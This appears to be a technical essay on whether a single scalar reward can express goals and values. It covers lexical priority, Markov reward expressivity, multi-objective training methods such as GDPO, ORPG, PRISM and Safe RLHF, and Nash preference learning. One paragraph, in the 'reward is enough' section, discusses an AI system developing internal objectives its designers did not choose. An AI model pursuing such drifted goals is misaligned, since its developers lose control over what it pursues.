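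The practical difficulty is that averaging over chances makes the size of the scores matter, as well as their order. On the first set of scores, a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes in the table averages 2.5, which is worse than a certain 3 for low profit without injury. On the second set it averages 500.5, which is far better than a certain 50. Both sets rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, preferences over lotteries determine the scores except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

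### What a penalty buys

Suppose a developer tries to prevent all violations of a rule by subtracting 1,000 from the reward for each one. An action with a 0.1% chance of a violation then has an average penalty of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so any gain above 1 outweighs it. Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 raises that average to 1,000, but an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation still has an average penalty of only 1. In general, a gain of *g* outweighs a penalty of *P* whenever the chance of a violation is below *g*/*P*, so no finite penalty gives the rule priority over every gain at every level of risk.

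*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the difference between a penalty and lexical priority with an agent that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. If the agent is penalized for the part of its path inside the region, the best path cuts through it because the shorter distance outweighs the penalty. If safety has lexical priority, the best path goes all the way round the region.

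A large enough penalty can still work in some settings. Suppose any two available policies either have the same chance of a violation or differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their other rewards never differ by more than 50. Then any penalty above 50,000 puts safety first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But a developer rarely knows the smallest difference in risk between two policies of a language model. Rare violations, like rare successes, are also hard to learn from, because most batches of outputs contain none, and a penalty of 50,000 dominates the occasional batch that contains one.

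A penalty lets a system accept the penalized outcome in exchange for enough reward elsewhere, which isn't always a defect. A delivery company that gave absolute priority to avoiding road accidents would never send out a van. Most people accept small risks of serious harm for modest benefits, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice. The main problem with a penalty is that it allows trade-offs even where the developer did not mean to.

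### Decision processes with lexical priority

In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can still be represented by lists of utilities. To compare two lotteries, one averages each entry over the possible outcomes, then finds the first entry where the two lists of averages differ. The lottery with the higher average there is preferred, regardless of the later entries.

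Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that make a series of decisions. They consider a goal with one critically unsafe outcome, where any chance of that outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers are enough to represent this goal. The first is the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome, and the second measures ordinary benefits, which matter only when two policies are equally safe. For example, a policy that is safe 99.9% of the time and earns 100 beats one that is safe 99.8% of the time and earns a million.

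Under standard assumptions, including discounting, they prove that such a problem always has a policy that makes no random choices and is best from every starting situation, just as a problem with a single reward does. Goals with a limit on an average may not have such a policy. The taxi company, for example, gets its best result by driving fast on a random half of its trips. So the familiar theory of optimal policies depends less on continuity than one might expect.

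Such a goal is hard to use in practice because two learned policies will almost never have exactly the same chance of an accident, so profit would almost never affect the choice between them. A measured difference of 0.001 percentage points might also be noise. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the more important objective before optimizing the next one, which brings back a limited trade-off between the two.

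### A majority that no score can match

Intransitive preferences may seem too confused to count as a goal, but a group of people can produce them even when each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same prompt:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators compare answers A, B and C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each answer loses to another by two votes to one. No score can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

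A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these nine judgements gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison, though the votes split 67% to 33% on every pair. Its average loss is about 0.693, while a model that could set each pair's probability separately could reach 0.637. Collecting votes from more people with the same three rankings would not improve the fit. The scores would also be the same if everyone in the group were indifferent between the answers.

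How much this matters depends on the developers' goal. If they want to satisfy a majority of annotators in every comparison, no scalar can express that goal. If they want to give people what they want on average, the equal scores may be right. With 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, each answer gets 6 points. Some training methods use the comparisons directly and can handle a cycle, but a scalar reward model has to replace the cycle with a transitive ranking, here a three-way tie.

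### Tasks that depend on earlier choices

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of the sequences of situations and actions an agent might go through. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

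One of their examples is similar to this. An agent passes through two rooms and goes left or right in each. The designer wants it to go left in one room and right in the other, in either order. With a Markov reward, the agent gets one amount for its choice in the first room and another for its choice in the second. The returns for left-right and right-left then have the same total as those for left-left and right-right, since both pairs contain each possible choice once. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, and if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the unacceptable ones do too.

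For a similar reason, a single reward cannot express the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. The correct move depends on which direction the agent took first, but the reward depends only on the agent's current square and action.

A scalar reward can express both tasks if it can depend on the past. In the two-room case, the designer could give 1 point in the second room if the agent's choice differed from its first, and 0 otherwise. The example therefore counts only against scalar rewards without memory. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to the axiom about time, and cite later work that solves the problem by adding the missing information to the agent's description of its situation.

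Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. In the two-room example, one reward could count left turns and another right turns, and the designer could accept any policy that earned at least 1 of each. Neither count needs a memory, but the designer has to set a minimum for each instead of adding them up.

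Reward also fails when a designer cares about situations that never occur. If two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a room it can't reach, they produce the same experiences and therefore the same return. Abel and colleagues count distinguishing them as a task that reward can't express. Bowling and colleagues exclude this task from their account of goals because both policies have the same results.

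To test whether inexpressible tasks were rare, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real designer would meet the problem.

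The same paper gives an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment, which is a demanding condition. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who isn't sure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write one reward that covers every possible environment, even if writing a separate reward for each would be easy.

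### The dispute over whether reward is enough

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that intelligence and all its associated abilities could arise from maximising reward. They imagined an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. In a sufficiently rich world, such an agent might need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. The designer does not have to reward these abilities directly, because the environment makes them useful for collecting pebbles.

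Silver, Sutton and their colleagues argued that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of several objectives, as well as trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and that a good general method of maximising reward would handle all these cases. In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton explained that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. The agent also needs a model of the world, and the pursuit of reward is meant to drive it to build one.

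Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with "Scalar reward is not enough". They accepted that one reward might produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argued that it represents goals poorly. They also reversed the point about generality, arguing that methods for vectors are more general because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Software can turn a vector of scores into a scalar, but it generally can't recover the vector from the scalar.

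That loss matters when priorities change. Suppose a self-driving car can take a route that uses 30 minutes and 4 litres of fuel, or one that uses 40 minutes and 2 litres. If each litre counts as much as 4 minutes, the totals are 46 and 48, so the first route is better. If fuel becomes more expensive and a litre counts as much as 6 minutes, the totals are 54 and 52, so the second is better. An agent that has learned only the totals 46 and 48 has to learn again from the new reward, while one that has learned time and fuel separately can switch routes at once. It still reduces each route to one number, but only after learning, when it chooses.

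Vamplew and colleagues add a safety argument for keeping an agent's objectives separate. Designers are unlikely to balance values correctly at the first attempt, and people's priorities change. With separate objectives, an overseer can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and adjust it. This helps, but not with a value that the designers forgot to include.

Defenders of a single reward can reply that an agent trained on one may develop several objectives. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might develop similarly, and that internal rewards could help it learn when the external reward is rare. They think building in the objectives is more practical, but concede that this is not an argument against the hypothesis.

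The comparison with evolution supports what Silver and colleagues say about how abilities arise more than what they say about controlling goals. Sexual drives evolved because they led to reproduction, but people who use contraception satisfy them without reproducing. An AI system trained on one reward may likewise develop internal objectives that stop serving that reward when circumstances change, and its designers would not have chosen those objectives.

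Silver and Sutton later acknowledged in "The Era of Experience" that a single reward does not at first sight seem suited to a general-purpose AI that users can steer (quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). They suggest letting a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment, so that the user can influence what the agent pursues. The reward is still one number at any moment, but it no longer has to represent a fixed balance of values.

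In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues take a middle position, recommending that we keep the reward hypothesis but recognise its limits. A developer who specifies a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, and should ask whether they suit the goal. Where they don't, the paper suggests considering constraints, measures of risk, goals stated in logic, or open-ended goals. It also points out that preferences are only one way to describe goals, so even the theorem of Bowling and colleagues begins with a choice about what a goal is.

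## Training on several rewards, constraints or comparisons

Developers often want a model to be both helpful and safe, or both correct and brief, and may score each quality separately. Training has to turn these scores into one change to the parameters, but developers can choose whether to combine the rewards, the advantages, the gradients or the policies. They can also set a limit on one score instead of giving it a weight, or replace scores with comparisons. The choice affects which policies training can reach and who decides how much each quality matters.

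### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a user asks a question whose full answer could be dangerous, and the model can respond in three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If helpfulness has weight *w* and harmlessness has weight 1 − *w*, the three responses' totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest total, even though neither of the other responses beats it on both scores.

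This matters less if only the averages count. A model that chooses between the full answer and the refusal with equal probability averages 0.5 on both scores, which is better than the partial answer on each. The partial answer is worth having only if each response must be balanced. That seems a reasonable requirement for dangerous questions, since refusing one user doesn't undo the harm from fully answering another.

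A scalar reward can express that demand if it isn't a weighted sum. If the reward for each response is the lower of its two scores, the partial answer earns 0.4, while the full answer, the refusal and a coin toss between them all earn 0. The developers have to take the lower score before averaging over responses, because otherwise the coin toss would earn 0.5 and beat the partial answer.

Weights can also fail to set the priorities that developers intend. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn than correctness. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model's answers were too long. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME),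 the share of overlong answers clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25.

Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better than simply adding the two rewards. Both methods give each answer a single number, but a short wrong answer gets 1 under the plain sum, the same as a long correct one, and 0 under the conditional reward. With the researchers' own training method, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

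### Normalising each reward separately

That training method, also called GDPO, corrects a side effect of using GRPO with several rewards. GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer and normalises only the totals. Suppose a group has two answers, and one meets neither of two criteria. If the other meets one criterion, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the other meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Meeting two criteria therefore counts no more than meeting one. (The paper gives these advantages as ±0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

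GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them up. An answer that meets both criteria then gets +1 for each, or +2 in total, while an answer that meets only one still gets +1. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch, which keeps the 2:1 ratio.

Normalising each reward separately does not recover every difference that adding the rewards hides. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two of which meet only one criterion while the third meets only the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO with equal weights would also give them zero, although Liu and colleagues say its advantages would be nonzero. The normalised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for one reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the other, so each answer's two values add to zero.

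GDPO gives more credit for rarer successes, so it can favor a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Suppose two answers in a group of four are correct but too long, one is short but wrong, and one is wrong and too long. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, about 0.58. GDPO gives each correct answer 0.42 and the short wrong one 0.73, because only one answer in the group was short. Developers can offset this by weighting the rewards, but the right weights would change as the model improved.

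GDPO still did better than GRPO in most of the experiments. The first task was calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that lets it distinguish totals of 1 and 2 in the two-answer example. That version reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

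The researchers trained three models on mathematics and tested each on five sets of problems. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons and produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. On AIME, GDPO cut the smallest model's share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%, while accuracy barely changed, from 29.8% to 29.4%. GRPO lowered the model's accuracy to 23.1%.

A later method, from *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reduces the weight on a reward during training as that reward's average approaches the maximum. In the simplest version, if the model averages 0.95 out of 1 for format and 0.4 for correctness, the weights fall to 5% and 60% of their original values, so the weight on correctness grows 12-fold relative to the weight on format. The method gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics. However, Wang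 and colleagues point out that a low average doesn't prove that the model can improve, and that the method doesn't protect skills the model has already learned.

### Combining gradients

Developers can compute a separate gradient for each reward and combine the gradients rather than the rewards. One method takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, but it does not let developers give one goal priority. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose whether two goals rank equally or one comes first. The choice matters when the gradients conflict, meaning that a small step along one would reduce the other goal's score.

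If the goals have equal standing, the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. If one goal has priority, its gradient stays as it is, and only the other gradient loses the conflicting part. With gradients of (3, 0) for correctness and (−1, 1) for brevity, the possible updates are:

| Rule | Update | Effect on correctness | Effect on brevity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
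| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| Equal standing | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 |
| Correctness has priority | (3, 1) | +9 | −2 |
| Brevity has priority | (0.5, 2.5) | +1.5 | +2 |

Giving correctness priority makes brevity worse in this case, because the rule protects only the more important goal.

When the gradients don't conflict, the method moves their contributions closer to equal size so that a long gradient doesn't dominate a short one. As with Quinton and Rey's aggregator, every update is the gradient of a weighted sum whose weights change from batch to batch. In the equal-standing row, the weights are about 1.33 for correctness and 2.5 for brevity.

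Fang and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model. When helpfulness and safety had equal priority, it averaged 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. In mathematics, where correctness had priority over a 4,000-token limit, its average accuracy of 66.7% was the highest of the methods tested. Part of that lead may come from its longer answers, which averaged 4,613 tokens on AIME, over the limit, while those of the three rival training methods averaged between 2,255 and 2,541. The result fits the developers' choice to put correctness first, but it doesn't show that the method would still be the most accurate if every method had to give equally short answers.

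Avoiding harm to any goal can also stop training at a point where a temporary loss on one goal would have led to gains on all of them. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives less weight to an objective that an update would harm when the other objectives gain enough from it. If the others' combined advantage is 2, for example, an advantage of −1 might count as only −0.24. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a language-model judge gave this method 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for a method based on the shortest average. Gains on most objectives can thus temporarily outweigh losses on the rest, which may be acceptable when the loss is in humour but less so when it is in safety.

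### Combining policies

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each reward. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy.

To choose the next token, the software runs every policy and combines the scores that they give to each candidate:

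combined score = weighted sum of the reward policies' scores − γ × negative policy's score

Here γ is the weight on the negative policy, and the other weights must add up to 1 + γ. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the next word must be either "Take" or "Ask". If γ is 0.5 and the helpful and safe policies have weights of 0.75 each, the scores might be:

| Word | Helpful policy | Safe policy | Negative policy | Combined |
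|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Take | 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The helpful policy alone would choose "Take" 73% of the time, but the combined policy chooses "Ask" 85% of the time. With weights of 1.25 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety, the combined policy would choose "Ask" only 56% of the time. Users can change these weights without retraining the model.

Each reward policy learns from a single reward, so PRISM uses several scalar objectives. The negative policy still needs one score built from all the rewards, and the policies affect one another through shared parameters.

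On two tests of science questions, PRISM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's overall score to 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of the gain came from following the required format more often. On the harder test, correct formatting rose from 26.3% under GDPO to 81.3% under PRISM, while accuracy rose from 28.4% to 33.0%. For a Qwen model of the same size, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points over the best rival, but one of PRISM's averages doesn't match the figures it summarises. Recalculating that average the same way as the others reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 0.6 points.

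### Limits and a moving multiplier

A developer may prefer to set a limit, such as "be as helpful as possible, but keep average harm below this level". The usual way to train with a limit is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts its size during training:

objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier, λ, is never negative. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

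For the taxi company, the cost of a trip is its safety score with the sign reversed, so it is 1 for a fast trip and −1 for a slow one, and the limit on average cost is 0. Since fast trips score 1 for speed and slow ones 0, a fast trip is worth 1 − λ and a slow one λ. If λ is 0.2, fast trips are worth 0.8 and slow ones 0.2, so the policy drives fast more often. Once more than half the trips are fast, the average cost is above the limit and λ starts to rise. When λ reaches 0.6, fast trips are worth 0.4 and slow ones 0.6, so the policy drives fast less often. The policy and λ are in balance when λ is 0.5 and half the trips are fast.

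At that point every trip is worth 0.5, so always driving fast would earn as much as the right mixture. No fixed value of λ makes the half-and-half policy the only best one. The limit holds because λ would rise again if the taxi drove fast too often. Training adjusts the policy to raise the same quantity that it adjusts λ to lower, so these two can also cycle without converging. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) brings many of these methods into one framework and proposes a variant designed to converge.

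*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models trained on human feedback. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide how to balance the two. For a question about how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer could be preferred for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness. Annotators also labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness data, then trained the policy with PPO. After three rounds, human evaluators judged the 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

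Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every possible answer, but this was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Unlike the original rule, an average limit lets low-cost answers offset a harmful one. One answer with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 average zero, although the first is very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet even the average limit, and seeks a statistical guarantee.

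Later methods mostly keep the multiplier and change how training uses it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that handle images, adds the product of the step size, λ and the average excess cost to the logarithm of λ. If λ is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the average excess cost is 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

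*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum for the multiplier and tests the method on a very small language model with 70 million parameters. If the maximum is too low, it can stop the multiplier from enforcing the limit. If λ could not exceed 0.4 in the taxi example, a fast trip would always be worth at least 0.6 and a slow one at most 0.4, so the taxi would drive fast on every trip and keep breaching the limit.

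### Choosing the weights after training

Developers can train one model to follow different reward weights and let the user choose them. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the weights at the start of the prompt, for example 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for humour. They train the model on many sets of weights so that it learns to answer differently for each.

Maximising a weighted sum of rewards may not produce a policy that balances them as the weights intend. In a small test, a simulated fisherman could catch fish or gather wood, and received a separate reward for each. The researchers used PPO to train a separate policy for each of nine weightings, from 0.1 for wood and 0.9 for fish to the reverse. Most of the policies did not match the balance in their weights, because one activity dominated.

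A simplified version of the task shows why. If each hour brings in either one fish or one piece of wood, and the weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, an hour of gathering wood always earns more reward, so the best policy never fishes. If wood's weight is 0.4 and fish's is 0.6, the best policy never gathers wood. Neither choice of weights produces the 60 to 40 balance that the person choosing them may have wanted.

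He and colleagues therefore treated the weights partly as targets, adding a penalty when the average rewards were too far from them. The method combines this penalty with the weighted sum using the shortest-average rule, so training again uses a single loss. Their one model came close to the requested balances and stayed on the Pareto front. Treating weights as targets makes sense only if the rewards are on comparable scales, since a target of 0.6 means little for a reward that runs from 0 to 100.

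One can also train a set of policies and let people choose between them. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model from each of several teachers, who may disagree. One teacher of a walking robot might care mostly about speed, and another about energy use. The method then trains a population of policies, each with its own weights on the teachers, and adjusts these weights to cover the range of useful trade-offs. In simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer than the rival methods to the results of an agent trained on the true rewards.

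Each policy in the set still maximises a weighted sum. Adikari and colleagues note that such policies make up only part of the Pareto front, called the convex coverage set. If the model could not choose at random between responses, the cautious partial answer would lie on the front but outside this set, so the user would not get it under any choice of weights.

### Comparisons without scores

Preference games don't use a score for each answer. A general preference model takes two answers to the same prompt and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, it doesn't have to derive that probability from two separate scores, so it can represent a majority cycle.

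Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use such a model to define a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that answer. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

best policy = the policy that maximises its lowest win rate against any rival

Because the game treats both players alike, such a policy wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

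In the three annotators' cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A policy that always gives the same answer loses to one of the others two-thirds of the time. An equal mixture of the three answers loses to each of them only half the time, and any other mixture loses to at least one of them more often than that. For example, if a policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, a policy that always gives C beats it about 54% of the time.

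Because a scalar reward model scores the three answers equally, maximising the reward does not favour the equal mixture over always giving A. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people each care about only one of the three comparisons, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups differ slightly in size, with one at 30% of the population and the others at 35% each, maximising the reward leads to the same answer every time. The Nash policy gives two of the answers 35% of the time each and the third 30% of the time.

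This does not always protect minorities. If A and B are the only options and 60% of people prefer A, the best policy in the game always gives A. The preference model also records how many people prefer each answer but not how strongly, so a mild preference counts as much as a serious objection.

Training on comparisons still uses a single number for each pair of answers. The current policy generates one answer and an alternative policy generates the other. The preference model estimates the probability that people prefer the current policy's answer, and training subtracts 0.5 to get the advantage. An answer with a 70% chance of being preferred gets an advantage of 0.2, and an ordinary policy-gradient step makes the policy more likely to generate it. The same answer could get a negative advantage when compared with a different answer, so the advantage isn't a fixed measure of quality.

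The choice of rival affects whether training converges. A policy that always gives A can improve by switching to C, then to B, and then back to A. Munos and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing the policy with a mixture of itself and the starting model. They also penalise the policy for moving too far from the starting model, which gives the game a single equilibrium. For a simple version of the method, they prove that the policy gets steadily closer to that equilibrium.

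They tested the approach on writing summaries. A large language model, acting as judge, preferred summaries from one of their best versions to those from ordinary reward-based training 59.8% of the time. The researchers caution that this isn't a fair comparison, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the idea beyond text, to diffusion models.

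### How the methods compare

| Method | What stays separate | Where a single number returns | Who sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The scores, until the reward is computed | The reward for each answer | Developers, through the weights |
| Conditional reward or lower of two scores | The scores, until the reward is computed | The reward for each answer | Developers, through the formula |
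| GDPO | The rewards, until each is normalised | The advantage of each answer | Developers' weights, along with how rare each success is |
| ORPG | The gradients | The loss for each batch, with changing weights | Developers, by choosing equal standing or a priority |
| PRISM | A policy for each reward | Each policy's reward, and the combined score of each token | Users, when they choose the weights |
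| Safe RLHF | Human judgements, reward model, cost model and limit | Reward minus λ times cost | Developers set the limit, and training adjusts λ |
| Model with weights in the prompt | The rewards and the user's weights | The loss for each batch | Users, within the range that training covered |
| LEMUR | A reward model for each teacher | The weighted reward of each policy | Users, by choosing a policy |
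| Nash learning from human feedback | Every pairwise comparison | The advantage of one answer over another | The people whose comparisons train the preference model, each counted equally |

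## Whether ethical values can be trained through a single number

Developers can keep several values apart for much of training, but all the methods compared above eventually produce a single reward, advantage or loss. Critics think that ethics is lost at that point. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training fits a model to a single score.
2. Fitting a model to a single score makes every consideration exchangeable for every other at some rate.
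3. Some moral considerations are not exchangeable in this way.

If all three claims are true, training cannot instil those considerations. The claim that training uses one score needs some qualification, since a model can also learn from critiques, comparisons or games with no common objective. But most reinforcement learning gives each output one score, and the dispute is mainly about how reducing values to a score affects them.

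### The case against a single score

The simplest worry is that a high score on one value can hide a serious failure on another, which Bao and colleagues describe as the scalar fallacy.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, compare ethics with medicine. A doctor runs many tests and decides which results matter most for the patient, rather than maximising a single health score. Insulin levels may matter more than blood pressure for one diabetic, but less for another at high risk of a stroke. Kloumann and Tygert expect law and ethics to be harder still, and conclude that trusted judges have to resolve conflicts case by case.

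Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* makes a more formal case, using results from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Suppose a system that allocates medical resources ranks populations by total wellbeing. It would rank 200,000 people with a wellbeing of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, above a thousand people with a wellbeing of 100, because the totals are 200,000 and 100,000. If it ranked by average wellbeing instead, adding another thousand people at 90 to the original thousand would lower the average from 100 to 95, but adding ten tortured people at −100 would lower it only to about 98, so the system would rank adding the tortured people higher.

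The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people find hard to accept. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human choices doesn't avoid this, because a learned objective that ranks every outcome must also violate one of the principles behind the theorem. He concludes that high-stakes systems should leave some comparisons open or treat them as uncertain. This uncertainty can't be negligible. For example, if four principles each require one comparison and the comparisons form a cycle, no ranking satisfies all four, so at least one principle must have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

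These theorems apply to complete rankings whether or not anyone puts them into numbers. A human committee that ranked every population consistently would have to choose among the same unwelcome conclusions. The theorems are a good reason not to demand a complete ranking, but they don't show that turning a sound judgement into a score distorts it.

### A verdict or a common measure

A number can measure how much of something a case contains or record a verdict on the whole case. The idea that a single score makes everything exchangeable is plausible for measurements but much less so for verdicts.

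Suppose someone has to choose between keeping a promise and doing a neighbour a favour. A judge decides that keeping a freely made promise is right, but that the favour comes first if the promise was made under threat. A weighted sum of promises kept and favours done can't match both verdicts, because a kept promise must be worth more than a favour in one case and less in the other. But the judge can still score the right choice 1 and the wrong one 0 in each case. A model can learn from those scores through policy-gradient training, although it has to work out from the description of the case when a promise matters.

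A developer could fix the weighted sum by counting promises made under threat separately, but many other circumstances affect how much a promise matters. The developer would have to list them all beforehand, whereas the judge can respond to each one as it comes up.

The judge's scores rank one choice above the other, but ranking things doesn't require a shared unit. Even Goodman, who thinks some choices are beyond AI, accepts this. There may be no unit for the enjoyment of watching television or falling in love, but most people could easily say which they would rather have. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", and that philosophers have used the word for several loosely related ideas. Some apply it to things we can rank but not measure, and others only to things we can't rank either. Only the lack of a ranking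 is an obstacle to a verdict.

Kloumann and Tygert point out that any behaviour maximises a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Such a function is useless because nobody can evaluate it beforehand. A number can still stand for a judge's verdict in training, because the judge can assess a new answer as soon as the model writes it. The trusted judges whom Kloumann and Tygert prefer to an objective function could therefore supply the rewards, if there were enough judges.

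A bare verdict leaves out the considerations behind it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish overall judgements, such as "right", from the considerations that contribute to them. Someone who sees a drowning child on the way to dinner with a friend ought to save the child, but the promise to the friend still counts for something, which is why an apology seems appropriate afterwards. If one reward represents moral goodness, an action can be good in only one respect, and the broken promise is not represented separately from the total.

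Knoks and Slavkovik find it more promising to give each moral value its own reward. They discuss a method that does this but ranks the values in a fixed order, and object that the ranking should depend on the case. They also think that rewards can't represent right and wrong, because rewards come in degrees. This objection seems less convincing when a judge gives only 1 or 0. Their concern about missing reasons is more serious, since an agent trained on verdicts may do the right thing with no justification except that it maximised the reward.

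### What averaging does to verdicts

Critics can reply that training averages the verdicts, which treats them as quantities. Suppose a judge marks a model on 98 minor cases and 2 grave ones, giving 1 for each right decision and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that gets every minor case right and both grave ones wrong averages 0.98. One that gets 90 minor cases and both grave ones right averages 0.92. Training would push the model toward the policy that fails in the grave cases, although the judge never said that a minor mistake was as bad as a grave one.

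If each grave case is instead worth 50 points, the totals are 98 and 190, and training favors the other policy. But whoever sets that value has reintroduced an exchange rate of 50 minor cases to one grave case, even though the judge used none in deciding the individual cases.

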